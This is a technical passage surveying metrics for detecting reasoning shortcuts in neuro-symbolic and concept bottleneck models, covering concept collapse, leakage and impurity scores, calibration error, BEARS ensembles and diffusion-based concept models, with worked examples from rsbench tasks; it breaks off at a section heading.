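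In *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, He and Li (2025) avoid this problem by working with the solutions directly. They show that a task is learnable exactly when only one solution fits its constraints. Otherwise, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. In four-bit parity, half of the eight solutions swap 0 and 1 at any given position, so the disagreement is as large as it can be for a yes/no concept.

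### When a low concept score indicates a shortcut

A reasoning shortcut fits the training labels by definition, so a low concept score is evidence of one only if the model has fitted those labels. Average label scores can obscure whether it has, as in the MNMath experiment, where the label consisted of two yes/no answers, one for each equation. A concept bottleneck model and an ordinary network both had an average label accuracy of 0.75 and a label F1 of 0.67. On balanced data, a model would get these scores if it always answered one question correctly and gave the same answer to the other every time. DeepProbLog did slightly better, with an accuracy of 0.80 ± 0.10 and an F1 of 0.73 ± 0.13. These averages would result if four of its five runs had an accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67, and the fifth scored 1.00 on both.

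If that is what happened, four of the runs never fitted the labels, so their poor concepts do not prove a shortcut. The fifth run would be a real shortcut, because concept accuracy was 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is too low and varies too little for any run to have read the digits well.

F1 scores can show that a model's concept errors are systematic even when some of its labels are wrong. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog had a label F1 of 0.94 and a concept F1 of 0.06. Misreading only one digit of a pair makes the sum wrong, so scattered errors in most of the digits would have made most of the sums wrong. Since few labels were wrong, most of the concept errors must be systematic and cancel out in the sums.

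Label F1 is worth checking as well as label accuracy. In the parity experiment, the ordinary network had a label accuracy of 0.98 but a label F1 of 0.60. The two figures cannot both be right if odd and even inputs are about equally common, as they are when all 16 combinations occur equally often. Either the test data were very unbalanced or one of the figures is wrong. DeepProbLog scored 0.99 on both, so its label results don't raise this doubt.

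In the driving tasks, evaluators can check each action separately. If a model predicts "stop" almost perfectly but often gets left turns wrong, errors in the concepts for stopping point to a shortcut, while errors in the concepts for turning left may only mean that the model needs more training.

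## Concept collapse, leakage and disentanglement

Concept accuracy and F1 do not distinguish a model that merges values from one that only swaps their names. Both scores also use only the most probable value of each concept and discard the rest of the extractor's numerical output. Researchers have therefore developed more specialised scores.

### Counting the values a model uses

Bortolotti and colleagues define concept collapse as

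Cls = 1 − p/m,

where p is the number of distinct values that the model predicts on the test set, and m is the number of distinct values that occur among the predictions, the true concepts or both. A digit classifier that only ever outputs four of the ten digits has a collapse of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Every predicted value also counts towards m, so m − p is the number of true values that the model never predicts.

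On MNAdd-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog had an average collapse of 0.61, which corresponds to using about four of the ten digits. Logic Tensor Networks had 0.70, or three digits. A network that reads each digit separately needs at least three to get all eight training sums right. For example, it can read 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5; and 4 and 9 as 7. Logic Tensor Networks may not have reached this solution, since their label F1 was only 0.66. Of the 35 shortcuts in this task, all use fewer than ten digits except the one that shifts every digit by 5.

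Together, concept F1 and collapse can sometimes identify a shortcut almost exactly. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. One of these, Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rules along with its concepts, had a label F1 of 0.94, a concept F1 of 0.07 and a collapse of 0.80. A model that reduces each digit to its parity, and so uses only two of its ten outputs, would have the same collapse and concept F1. Its concept F1 would average 0.07 because each of the two outputs is right for only one of the five digits it covers, which gives it an F1 of 1/3, and the other eight outputs score zero.

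### When the collapse score misleads

Collapse measures merging, so a low collapse is no evidence of good concepts. A model that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0, has a collapse of 0 because it uses all ten digits, although every concept is wrong. Random guessing also gives a collapse of about 0.

A more serious problem is that collapse counts a value predicted once as much as one predicted a thousand times. The test set of MNAdd-EvenOdd contains 1,920 digits. If a model predicted 4 for 1,911 of them and each of the other nine digits once, its collapse would be 0. Weighting the values by how often the model predicts them would solve this. The exponential of the entropy of the predictions, a common measure of the effective number of values, is 1.04 for this model.

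In the driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues treat each combination of the 21 yes/no concepts as one value. This creates the opposite problem, because collapse can be high even when a model has merged nothing. Suppose the test set contains 100 combinations, all without the concept "follow", and a model gets everything right except that it always predicts "follow". It predicts 100 combinations, none of them among the 100 true ones, so p = 100, m = 200 and the collapse is 0.5, even though 95% of its concept values are correct. Wrong combinations can also hide merging. A model that predicts only 50 of the 100 true combinations, but also 900 that do not occur in the data, has a collapse of 50/1,000 = 0.05.

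A collapse above 0.5 is safer to interpret because it means the model must have merged some values. Since m cannot exceed the number of predicted values plus the number of true values, a score that high is possible only if the model predicts fewer distinct values than the data contain. On SDD-OIA, the average collapse was 0.86 for DeepProbLog and 0.81 for Logic Tensor Networks, which is good evidence of merging. The ordinary network's 0.43 could have occurred without merging.

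Comparisons between models also depend on how they were trained. On Kand-Logic, collapse was 0.69 for DeepProbLog and 0.00 for Logic Tensor Networks, but the published settings for this task give Logic Tensor Networks, and not DeepProbLog, a loss term that rewards varied concept predictions. The Logic Tensor Networks' predictions were still poor, with a concept F1 of 0.35. Similarly, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, reduced collapse on the parity task but did not improve concept F1.

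### The MNMath experiment

In the MNMath experiment, a model decides whether two sums are equal and whether two products are equal. The experiment is a good test of the collapse score because two models had the same concept F1 but almost opposite collapse scores. Bortolotti and colleagues trained each model five times and gave annotations for the digits 0, 5 and 9 to the concept bottleneck model.

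| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary network | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The collapse of 0.01 reported for DeepProbLog is probably zero. With ten digits, the collapse of a single run is a multiple of 0.1, so the average of five runs must be a multiple of 0.02.

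DeepProbLog and the ordinary network seem to have behaved alike, even though their collapse scores imply that DeepProbLog used all ten digits and the ordinary network only two. A model that alternates between two digits regardless of the image has a concept accuracy of 10% and a macro F1 of about 3%, which is close to what both models scored. The test set contains 2,400 digits, so DeepProbLog could have predicted mainly two digits and still had a collapse of zero by predicting each of the other eight once. The ordinary network's collapse score is also uncertain, because the researchers write in one place that noise from their concept extraction method can lower the measured collapse, and in another that the method can lead to overestimates.

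The supposed shortcut of reading every digit as 4 would accept false equations as well as true ones. Its collapse would be 0.9, higher than any of the three averages. If the digits were drawn at random, it would also get most labels wrong, because the two sums would be equal in only 6.7% of inputs and the two products in only 5.7%.

A model that ignores the images could match the label scores of the concept bottleneck model and the ordinary network, so both may have learned nothing useful.

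### Information hidden in soft scores

An extractor usually outputs a number for each concept, such as 0.97 for "red light". A learned inference layer can exploit small differences between these numbers. Leakage occurs when the numbers carry information that the concept does not contain.

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero et al., 2023) constructs an extreme case of leakage with five yes/no concepts. Every "no" has a score between 0 and 0.05, and every "yes" a score between 0.95 and 1. Each range is divided into 16 intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and the score falls in the interval that matches. Rounding the scores always gives the correct values, so accuracy and F1 are perfect and collapse is zero, even though all five concepts can be read from any one score.

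Leakage often arises because the list of concepts omits something the task requires. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode this in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's information about the cancer's spread.

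Leakage is mainly a problem for models that learn their inference layer. DeepProbLog's rules use a concept score such as 0.97 only as a probability, so they cannot extract extra information encoded in its digits. Parisini and colleagues also note that "hard" concept bottleneck models have no leakage by construction. These models round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the inference layer, which is trained separately from the extractor.

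Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy H is the total uncertainty about a variable. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ the true one and y the label. It measures how much more the prediction reveals about the label than the true concept does.

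This score can also detect some reasoning shortcuts. In the earlier example with 100 driving scenes, the faulty extractor reports "red light" exactly when the car has to stop, so this concept removes all uncertainty about the label. A correct "red light" concept would remove only 57% of it, so the leakage score for "red light" is 0.43. The score for "pedestrian" is zero because the extractor never reports one.

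If a predicted concept depends only on its own true concept, it cannot carry more information about the label than the true concept does. Its concepts-task leakage score is then zero, however badly the model has renamed or merged the concept's values. A digit classifier that processes each image separately meets this condition, so concepts-task leakage would miss every shortcut in MNAdd-EvenOdd.

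The interconcept leakage score measures whether predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

In the driving example, this formula gives 0/0 because "pedestrian" never varies and so has zero entropy. Published values may also not be comparable, because *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same name for a version that divides both terms by the entropies of the predicted concepts.

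Other researchers measure leakage through performance. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. This does not work for tasks like digit addition, where the true concepts determine the label, so the best predictor is already 100% accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains one linear classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, starting with the concepts that correlate least with the label. If the predicted versions of these concepts give a higher label F1 than the true ones, they must contain extra information.

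### Disentanglement

A model's concepts are disentangled if each predicted concept matches a single true concept, apart from a reversible renaming of its values. Bortolotti and colleagues use this as one of two requirements for models that learn their own rules. The other is that the concepts and rules together always give the correct label.

The best-known way to measure disentanglement is with the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. Evaluators train a predictor for each true concept, using all the predicted concepts as inputs. They then estimate how important each input was, for example from the weights of a linear model or the importance scores of a random forest. This gives a matrix with a row for each predicted concept and a column for each true one, from which they calculate three scores:

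- **Disentanglement** shows whether a predicted concept is useful for only one true concept. Evaluators convert its row into shares that add up to 1 and subtract the entropy of these shares from 1, using the number of true concepts as the base of the logarithm. They then average over the rows, giving more weight to predicted concepts with greater total importance.
- **Completeness** applies the same calculation to the columns, to show whether a single predicted concept captures each true one.
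- **Informativeness** is the accuracy or error of the predictors.

Suppose that 80% of the faulty "red light" concept's importance is in predicting real red lights and 20% is in predicting pedestrians. Its disentanglement is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Completeness is a perfect 1, because "red light" is the only predicted concept that helps predict either red lights or pedestrians. If a model swapped "yes" and "no" for every concept, all three scores would be perfect, because the predictors would learn to reverse the swap.

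Completeness in this sense has nothing to do with whether a list of concepts is complete enough to determine the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the DCI disentanglement score on their five concepts with hidden information. It fell only from 99.99% for clean concept scores to 99.50% for contaminated ones, and three other disentanglement measures did not change significantly. The DCI result makes sense because each true concept can already be predicted perfectly from its own score, so the predictors gain nothing from using hidden copies in other scores.

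### Impurity scores

To detect hidden copies, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores of their own. The **oracle impurity score** takes the concepts one pair at a time:

1. For each pair i and j, train a small network to predict the true concept j from the output for concept i alone. Record its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).
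2. Repeat this with the true concept i as the input, to find out how much the concepts reveal about each other anyway.
3. Subtract the second table of AUCs from the first, square all the differences, add them up and take the square root. Multiply the result by 2/k, where k is the number of concepts, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

If two concepts are independent and the output for one also predicts the other perfectly, one AUC rises from 0.5 to 1 and the score is 0.5. On the five contaminated concepts, the score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%.

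The **niche impurity score** measures information spread over several outputs. For each true concept, evaluators remove the outputs whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold, then test how well a small network can predict the concept from the remaining outputs. They average the resulting AUCs over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 should mean the remaining outputs contain no information about the concept. In the same experiment, this score rose only from 66% to 72%.

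Ordinary concept errors can raise both the oracle and niche impurity scores. Suppose an extractor predicts two independent, balanced concepts as yes or no, with random errors in 10% of cases and no leakage. The AUC of each output for its own concept falls from 1 to 0.9, which gives an oracle impurity of 0.14. Each output's correlation with its own concept is 0.8, so the network can no longer be prevented from using that output at thresholds above 0.8. The niche impurity is then about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

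### How reliable the leakage scores are

Parisini and colleagues observed such false alarms in real models. Hard concept bottleneck models cannot leak, but their oracle impurity was clearly above zero on every dataset and their niche impurity was very high. The oracle score also varied considerably between calculations for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks. The researchers' own two scores stayed close to zero.

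They also compared two models whose concept accuracy rounded to 100% on a dataset of rendered shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's inference layer did as well as a layer trained on true concepts, while the other's fell 67 percentage points short. The leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as worse, which accuracy could not do.

Across eight datasets, concepts-task leakage had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this loss of accuracy, higher than the oracle impurity score on every dataset. The evidence for interconcept leakage is weaker. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform the oracle score on all datasets, but in their results interconcept leakage has a slightly lower correlation than the oracle score on three of the eight.

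Another reason for caution is that Parisini and colleagues were testing their own scores. They acknowledge that a model can leak without losing accuracy when it receives the true concepts. Their scores also rely on estimates of mutual information, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided because they are sensitive to their settings. The field has not settled on a replacement, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both impurity scores.

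Some failures go undetected by all of these measures. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.0017 for the model ECBM, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. ECBM predicts the label directly from the image and not from its concepts, so its nearly perfect score does not indicate whether the concepts explain the decision. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that neither impurity score revealed whether a model predicts a concept from the relevant part of the image, because both only compare outputs with annotations.

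Researchers also disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign when the concepts are incomplete. For example, an animal classifier with no concept for scales may need to carry that information elsewhere to recognise reptiles. The paper also argues that much of the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is inconclusive, because researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability. The argument about incomplete concepts hardly applies to the synthetic tasks in rsbench, where the listed concepts determine the label, so a model needs no extra information.

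The table compares the scores on five kinds of failure. Its last row refers to models with learned rules, because when the rules are fixed and correct, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones always gives the right label.

| Score | Merged values (2 and 5 both read as 4) | Renamed values (3 and 5 swapped) | One concept also stands for another ("red light" for pedestrians) | Extra information in soft scores | Label bypasses the concepts |
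|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept F1 | yes, but not separately from other errors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Concept collapse | yes, unless stray predictions hide it | no | if some combinations disappear | no | no |
| Concepts-task leakage | no | no | often | yes, about the label | no |
| Interconcept leakage | not reliably | no | if both predictions vary | yes, about other concepts | no |
| DCI | lower informativeness | no | lower disentanglement | barely | no |
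| Oracle impurity | yes, but not separately from leakage | no | yes | yes, about other concepts | no |
| Niche impurity | not reliably | no | not reliably | weakly | no |
| Accuracy after replacing predicted concepts with true ones | often | yes | often | often | no |

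## Whether a model's confidence reveals doubtful concepts

If an extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.99, people will also assume that the light is almost certainly red, but a model with a reasoning shortcut can be just as confident in a wrong concept. Marconato and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that models should at least be aware of their shortcuts. An aware model assigns high confidence to concepts that the labels and rules determine and low confidence to the rest, so users know which concepts to check.

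In the ambulance example, if the extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light, the rules give "go" a probability of 1 in an emergency and the ambulance drives on. If the extractor instead gave equal probability to "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian", the probability of "go" would be 0.5, and the designers could make the ambulance stop whenever the probability is that low.

### Expected calibration error

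A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|, summed over every bin B.

Here n is the number of predictions, |B| is the number in bin B, acc(B) is the share of those that are correct, and conf(B) is their average confidence.

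Suppose a classifier reads ten digits. It has a confidence of 0.95 on six of them and 0.6 on the other four, and it gets three right in each group. The first bin contributes 0.6 × |0.5 − 0.95| = 0.27 and the second 0.4 × |0.75 − 0.6| = 0.06, so the ECE is 0.33.

If a model is fully confident in every concept, its ECE is the share of concepts it gets wrong. In MNAdd-Half, a model with a shortcut classifies only 43% of the digits correctly, so its ECE would be 57% if it were fully confident.

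### Calibrated but wrong

Suppose the car must stop in 100 scenes, 50 with only a red light and 50 with only a pedestrian. One shortcut predicts a red light and no pedestrian in every scene, and another predicts the reverse. Both predict with full confidence and get each concept right half the time, so each has an ECE of 0.5.

An equal mixture of the two shortcuts gives each concept a probability of 0.5 in every scene, so its ECE is 0. It also outputs "stop" every time. But it still cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a red light, and its concept accuracy is 50%, the same as either shortcut's.

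The mixture's ECE is perfect only because there are as many red-light scenes as pedestrian scenes. With 75 red lights and 25 pedestrians, the mixture would still assign each concept a probability of 0.5, and its ECE would be 0.25 for each. All 100 scenes have the label "stop", so the proportions cannot be learned from the labels. Training on labels can therefore spread a model's probability over the possible readings, but it cannot ensure that the probabilities match how often each reading is right.

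Errors can also cancel out within a bin. If a classifier always reads 2s correctly and always misreads 3s, with a confidence of 0.5 in every prediction, its ECE is 0 on a dataset with equal numbers of 2s and 3s.

### How BEARS works

Marconato and colleagues set three requirements for an aware model:

- **calibration**: it is accurate and confident on concepts that no shortcut affects, and has low confidence in the others;
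- **performance**: its labels remain accurate;
- **cost**: it does not need expensive concept annotations.

The second requirement excludes trivial solutions. For example, a classifier that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 is calibrated on balanced data, but it can't solve the addition task.

Their method, BEARS (short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts"), trains several extractors that fit the labels with different concepts, then averages their predictions. It relies on the result that, under invertibility and determinism, every extractor that fits the labels perfectly is a mixture of the deterministic solutions. In MNAdd-Half with outputs from 0 to 4, all three solutions map 0 to 0, so any mixture gives that reading a probability of 1. Each maps 2 to a different digit (2, 3 or 4), so an equal mixture gives each of those readings a probability of one-third.

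BEARS trains its extractors one after another. The first one learns from the labels as usual. Each later extractor, number t, maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ H(p_t).

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the extractor's concept distribution is from the ensemble's average. It cannot exceed log t, because the average includes the new extractor. The third rewards an extractor for being uncertain by itself, and the researchers switched it off for the digit tasks.

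The weight γ₁ needs careful tuning, because all the extractors learn the same shortcut if it is too low and start to get labels wrong if it is too high. Marconato and colleagues chose the weights by label performance and by how much the extractors disagreed, neither of which requires concept annotations.

The ensembles had five extractors for the digit tasks and Kand-Logic, and 20 for BDD-OIA. Five extractors could in principle cover all three solutions of MNAdd-Half, but the other tasks have far more solutions than extractors. Even so, disagreement between two extractors is enough to lower the confidence in a concept.

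### Results on the digit and driving tasks

The researchers compared BEARS with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with random neurons switched off. The Laplace approximation averages over small changes to the trained weights. Deep ensembles combine several networks and encourage them to differ, without regard to the rules. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models output a normal distribution for each concept. The table gives the concept ECE on MNAdd-Half in percent, first on ordinary test data and then on unseen pairs of digits.

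| Method | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 / 87 | 71 / 88 | 70 / 87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 69 / 86 | 70 / 88 | 69 / 87 |
| Laplace approximation | 65 / 82 | 59 / 75 | 55 / 73 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 64 / 80 | 70 / 88 | 69 / 86 |
| Deep ensemble | 64 / 77 | 64 / 78 | 69 / 87 |
| BEARS | 37 / 38 | 38 / 37 | 36 / 32 |

Concept accuracy on the ordinary test data was 42% or 43% with every method, so BEARS changed the models' confidence but not their concepts. Confidence in the labels did not reveal the concept errors, since the unmodified models had a label ECE of only 1% or 2%.

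The highest values in the table do not fit the definition of ECE. If 43% of DeepProbLog's concepts are right, overconfidence can contribute at most 57 points to its 69% ECE. The remaining 12 points would have to come from digits it predicted correctly but with low confidence, which is unlikely because it predicts the sums accurately and confidently. The evaluation code may have matched some predictions with the wrong annotations.

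The figures for MNAdd-EvenOdd do not have this problem and show a similar improvement. BEARS reduced the concept ECE from 81% to 25% for DeepProbLog, from 82% to 34% for the semantic loss and from 64% to 11% for Logic Tensor Networks. It also raised DeepProbLog's label accuracy from 71% to 93%, although its label ECE rose from 11% to 21%.

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog and reported that BEARS reduced its average concept ECE from 84% to 58%. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) found bugs in the code for the metrics and re-evaluated the same runs. The corrected ECEs are 39% and 16%, so the improvement is about as large as before. But the correction sharply lowered the concept F1 scores, from 34% to 10% for DeepProbLog and from 42% to 19% for BEARS. They also found the bugs in the rsbench code, so other published BDD-OIA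 scores may need correcting too.

### Choosing which concepts to annotate

Marconato and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty can help people decide what to annotate. They used DeepProbLog on Kand-Logic, where each annotation gives the shape and colour of one figure. They began with ten annotated red squares, because the model could not learn the task without any annotations. In each round after that, they annotated the ten figures for which the model's predictions had the highest entropy over combinations of shape and colour.

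With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 of these annotations. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen figures. The red squares leave blue and yellow interchangeable, so a single model can learn the wrong colour names and still be confident about every figure. An ensemble whose members disagree about blue and yellow has high entropy for exactly the figures that would show which colour is which.

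The result is useful, but it comes from one task and one architecture. BEARS is also slower to train. On MNAdd-Half, BEARS took 0.073 seconds per training batch for its fifth extractor, compared with 0.017 for a deep ensemble member and 0.011 for plain DeepProbLog.

### Why many models cannot express this doubt

Most neuro-symbolic models predict each concept independently given the image. In a scene that requires the car to stop, suppose such a model gives "red light" a probability of r and "pedestrian" a probability of p. Then

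p(stop) = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p).

If r and p are both 0.5, "neither" has a probability of 0.25. "Neither" implies "go", so the label "stop" gets only 0.75, and training penalises the model for the shortfall. To give "stop" a probability of 1, the model must be certain of at least one of the two concepts, even though the label does not show which one is present.

The 50/50 mixture of two shortcuts avoids this penalty because it never predicts "neither". The two models have the same ECE, since both give each concept a probability of 0.5. Only their label probabilities differ, so evaluators need to report label accuracy alongside the ECE.

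As the earlier count for exclusive or showed, an independent model cannot split its probability between 01 and 10 without making the label less certain. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that the usual losses bias independent models towards overconfidence. They also prove that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another, which makes training harder. In the exclusive-or example, a model cannot move gradually from 01 to 10 without making the correct label less likely along the way.

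This limitation comes from how people usually set up these models. BEARS averages the predictions of several extractors, and this average can represent dependence between concepts even though each extractor predicts them independently. DeepProbLog can also represent dependent concepts if the programmer adds extra variables, but the experiments described here did not include them.

### Revealing concepts one at a time

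The neurosymbolic diffusion models that van Krieken and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoid the problem by predicting concepts in sequence:

1. All concepts start out masked, which means that their values are hidden.
2. The model picks a masked concept at random and samples its value, using the image and the values already revealed.
3. It repeats this until no concept is masked, and the rules then give a label.
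4. It runs the whole process many times and outputs the most frequent label. The share of runs in which a concept has a given value is the model's confidence in that value.

In the driving example, the model might sample "red light" as yes or no with equal probability, then set "pedestrian" to the opposite value. Every run leads to "stop", but the model still gives each concept a probability of one half.

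During training, the model samples concepts that agree with the correct label, masks some of them and learns to restore the masked ones. The loss also has terms that reward correct labels and varied samples. The conditional version of the variety term covers only concept combinations that agree with the label, while the unconditional version covers all combinations.

The table compares these models' scores with the recomputed scores for DeepProbLog and BEARS, all in percent. The last two columns are for unseen pairs of digits.

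| Task and model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE | Label accuracy, unseen pairs | Concept accuracy, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNAdd-Half** | | | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 39.0 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 99.1 | 79.4 | 37.9 | 10.9 | 57.2 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 61.8 |
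| **MNAdd-EvenOdd** | | | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 97.5 | 0.4 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

The conditional diffusion model is by far the best calibrated on both tasks. But on MNAdd-EvenOdd, where its concept ECE was only 2.6%, it misread four out of five digits and got almost no unseen sums right. Its higher concept accuracy on MNAdd-Half must come from the training method's bias towards certain readings, because the labels in that task fit some incorrect readings of 2, 3 and 4 as well as the correct ones. The improvement may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

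On BDD-OIA, diffusion did about as well as BEARS. Its concept ECE was 18.9%, against 16.0% for BEARS, and its concept F1 was 18.5%, against 19.3%. Its label F1 was slightly higher (61.7% against 60.8%), but plain DeepProbLog had the highest, at 63.7%.

Van Krieken and colleagues also tried taking the most probable value of each digit separately and then adding the digits. On the ordinary test data, this reduced the conditional model's label accuracy from 99% to 60% on MNAdd-Half and from 99% to 25% on MNAdd-EvenOdd. If a model assigns similar probabilities to reading a pair as 2 and 3 or as 3 and 2, choosing each digit separately can produce 2 and 2. Confidence values for individual concepts therefore omit what the model has learned about which values belong together.

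The good calibration also depended on tuning the weight of the variety term. The researchers searched for a value that balanced calibration against accuracy on validation data. If they used concept calibration for this, as seems likely, a developer who has only labels could not repeat the search.

### The limits of confidence as a warning

Computing the concept ECE requires annotated concepts, at least for a test set. Developers can compute entropy without annotations, so they can always list the concepts a model is least certain about. But they need annotations to check whether the model is uncertain about the right concepts. Blurred images and insufficient training can also lower its confidence.

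Low confidence also doesn't show which concept is correct, and the correct one may not be among the candidates. Suppose three of the five extractors in a BEARS ensemble for MNAdd-Half learn one shortcut and two learn the other. The ensemble is then at most 60% confident in its readings of 2, 3 and 4, but all the readings are wrong, and the correct ones have a probability of zero. Its ECE would be 0.57 × 0.6, or 34%, close to the 36% to 38% that Marconato and colleagues measured.

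High confidence doesn't prove that a concept is correct either. If all 20 extractors trained on BDD-OIA classify riders as people, the ensemble will label a cyclist as a pedestrian with high confidence, so its confidence won't prompt anyone to annotate that image.

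## Testing models whose rules are learned or whose concepts are hidden

The tests described so far assume that a model receives the right rules and outputs concepts that people can read. A concept bottleneck model has to learn its rules from data, and an ordinary neural network has no named concepts. Researchers test both kinds of model on tasks from rsbench, but the scores don't mean quite the same thing as in the earlier tests.

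### Joint reasoning shortcuts

A model that learns its rules can go wrong in its concept map α, in its learned rules β, or in both. In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues count the pair as correct if

α(g) = ψ(π(g)) and β(c) = β*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here β* is the true rules, π changes the order of the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept without merging any. A model may therefore rename its concepts as long as its rules undo the renaming, as in the earlier example of an addition table learned with 3 and 5 swapped.

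A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that fits the training labels as well as possible but is not correct in this sense.

Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate it with the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first:

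| Pair | Example | Concepts | Model's answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both even | 2 and 8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both odd | 3 and 7 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, then even | 7 and 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, then odd (not in training) | 4 and 7 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The concepts are wrong because they merge ten digits into two values, and subtraction is the wrong rule. Applied to the true digits 8 and 2, subtraction would give 6, but the label can only be 0 or 1. The two errors cancel out on all the training pairs, and the model fails only when an even digit comes first.

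Adding the missing pairs to the training data would correct the rule, since the model would have to answer 1 whenever its two concepts differ. The model could still merge the digits, so a joint shortcut would remain.

### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

Bortolotti and colleagues count joint shortcuts by going through all pairs of concept maps and rules, keeping those that predict every training label correctly, and removing those in which both the concept map and the rule are correct.

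Ordinary digit addition has no joint shortcuts if the training data contain all hundred pairs and the same network reads each digit separately. When the rules are learned, the sums of equal digits keep the network from treating different digits as the same, and the labels then determine every cell of the addition table. These sums also rule out shortcuts when the rules are given.

The parity task has many. For the smallest versions of this task, the paper reports these approximate counts:

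| Digit values | Shortcuts with given rules | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The numbers in the third column are large mostly because they count rules separately even when they differ only in parts that have no effect. With four possible digit values, the learned rule is a table with 16 cells. A model that outputs only two of the values uses four of these cells, and the other 12 can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways without changing any answer. The last column counts tables that differ only in unused cells as one, which gives a better idea of the added difficulty. By this count, learning the rules roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digit values and multiplies it by 16 for eight.

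Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood has correct concepts and rules. The proof assumes that the inference layer does not become more certain of a label when the extractor divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different labels.

Most of the architectures they tested meet this assumption, but a learned linear layer may not. Suppose concept A gives three labels the scores 10, 9 and 0, and concept B gives them 0, 9 and 10. After a softmax, A makes the first label 73% probable, and B makes the third label 73% probable. An equal mixture of A and B gives the scores 5, 9 and 5, which make the second label 96% probable. The extractor can therefore use the mixture as an extra symbol, which is a form of the leakage discussed earlier.

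### How evaluators match names and score rules

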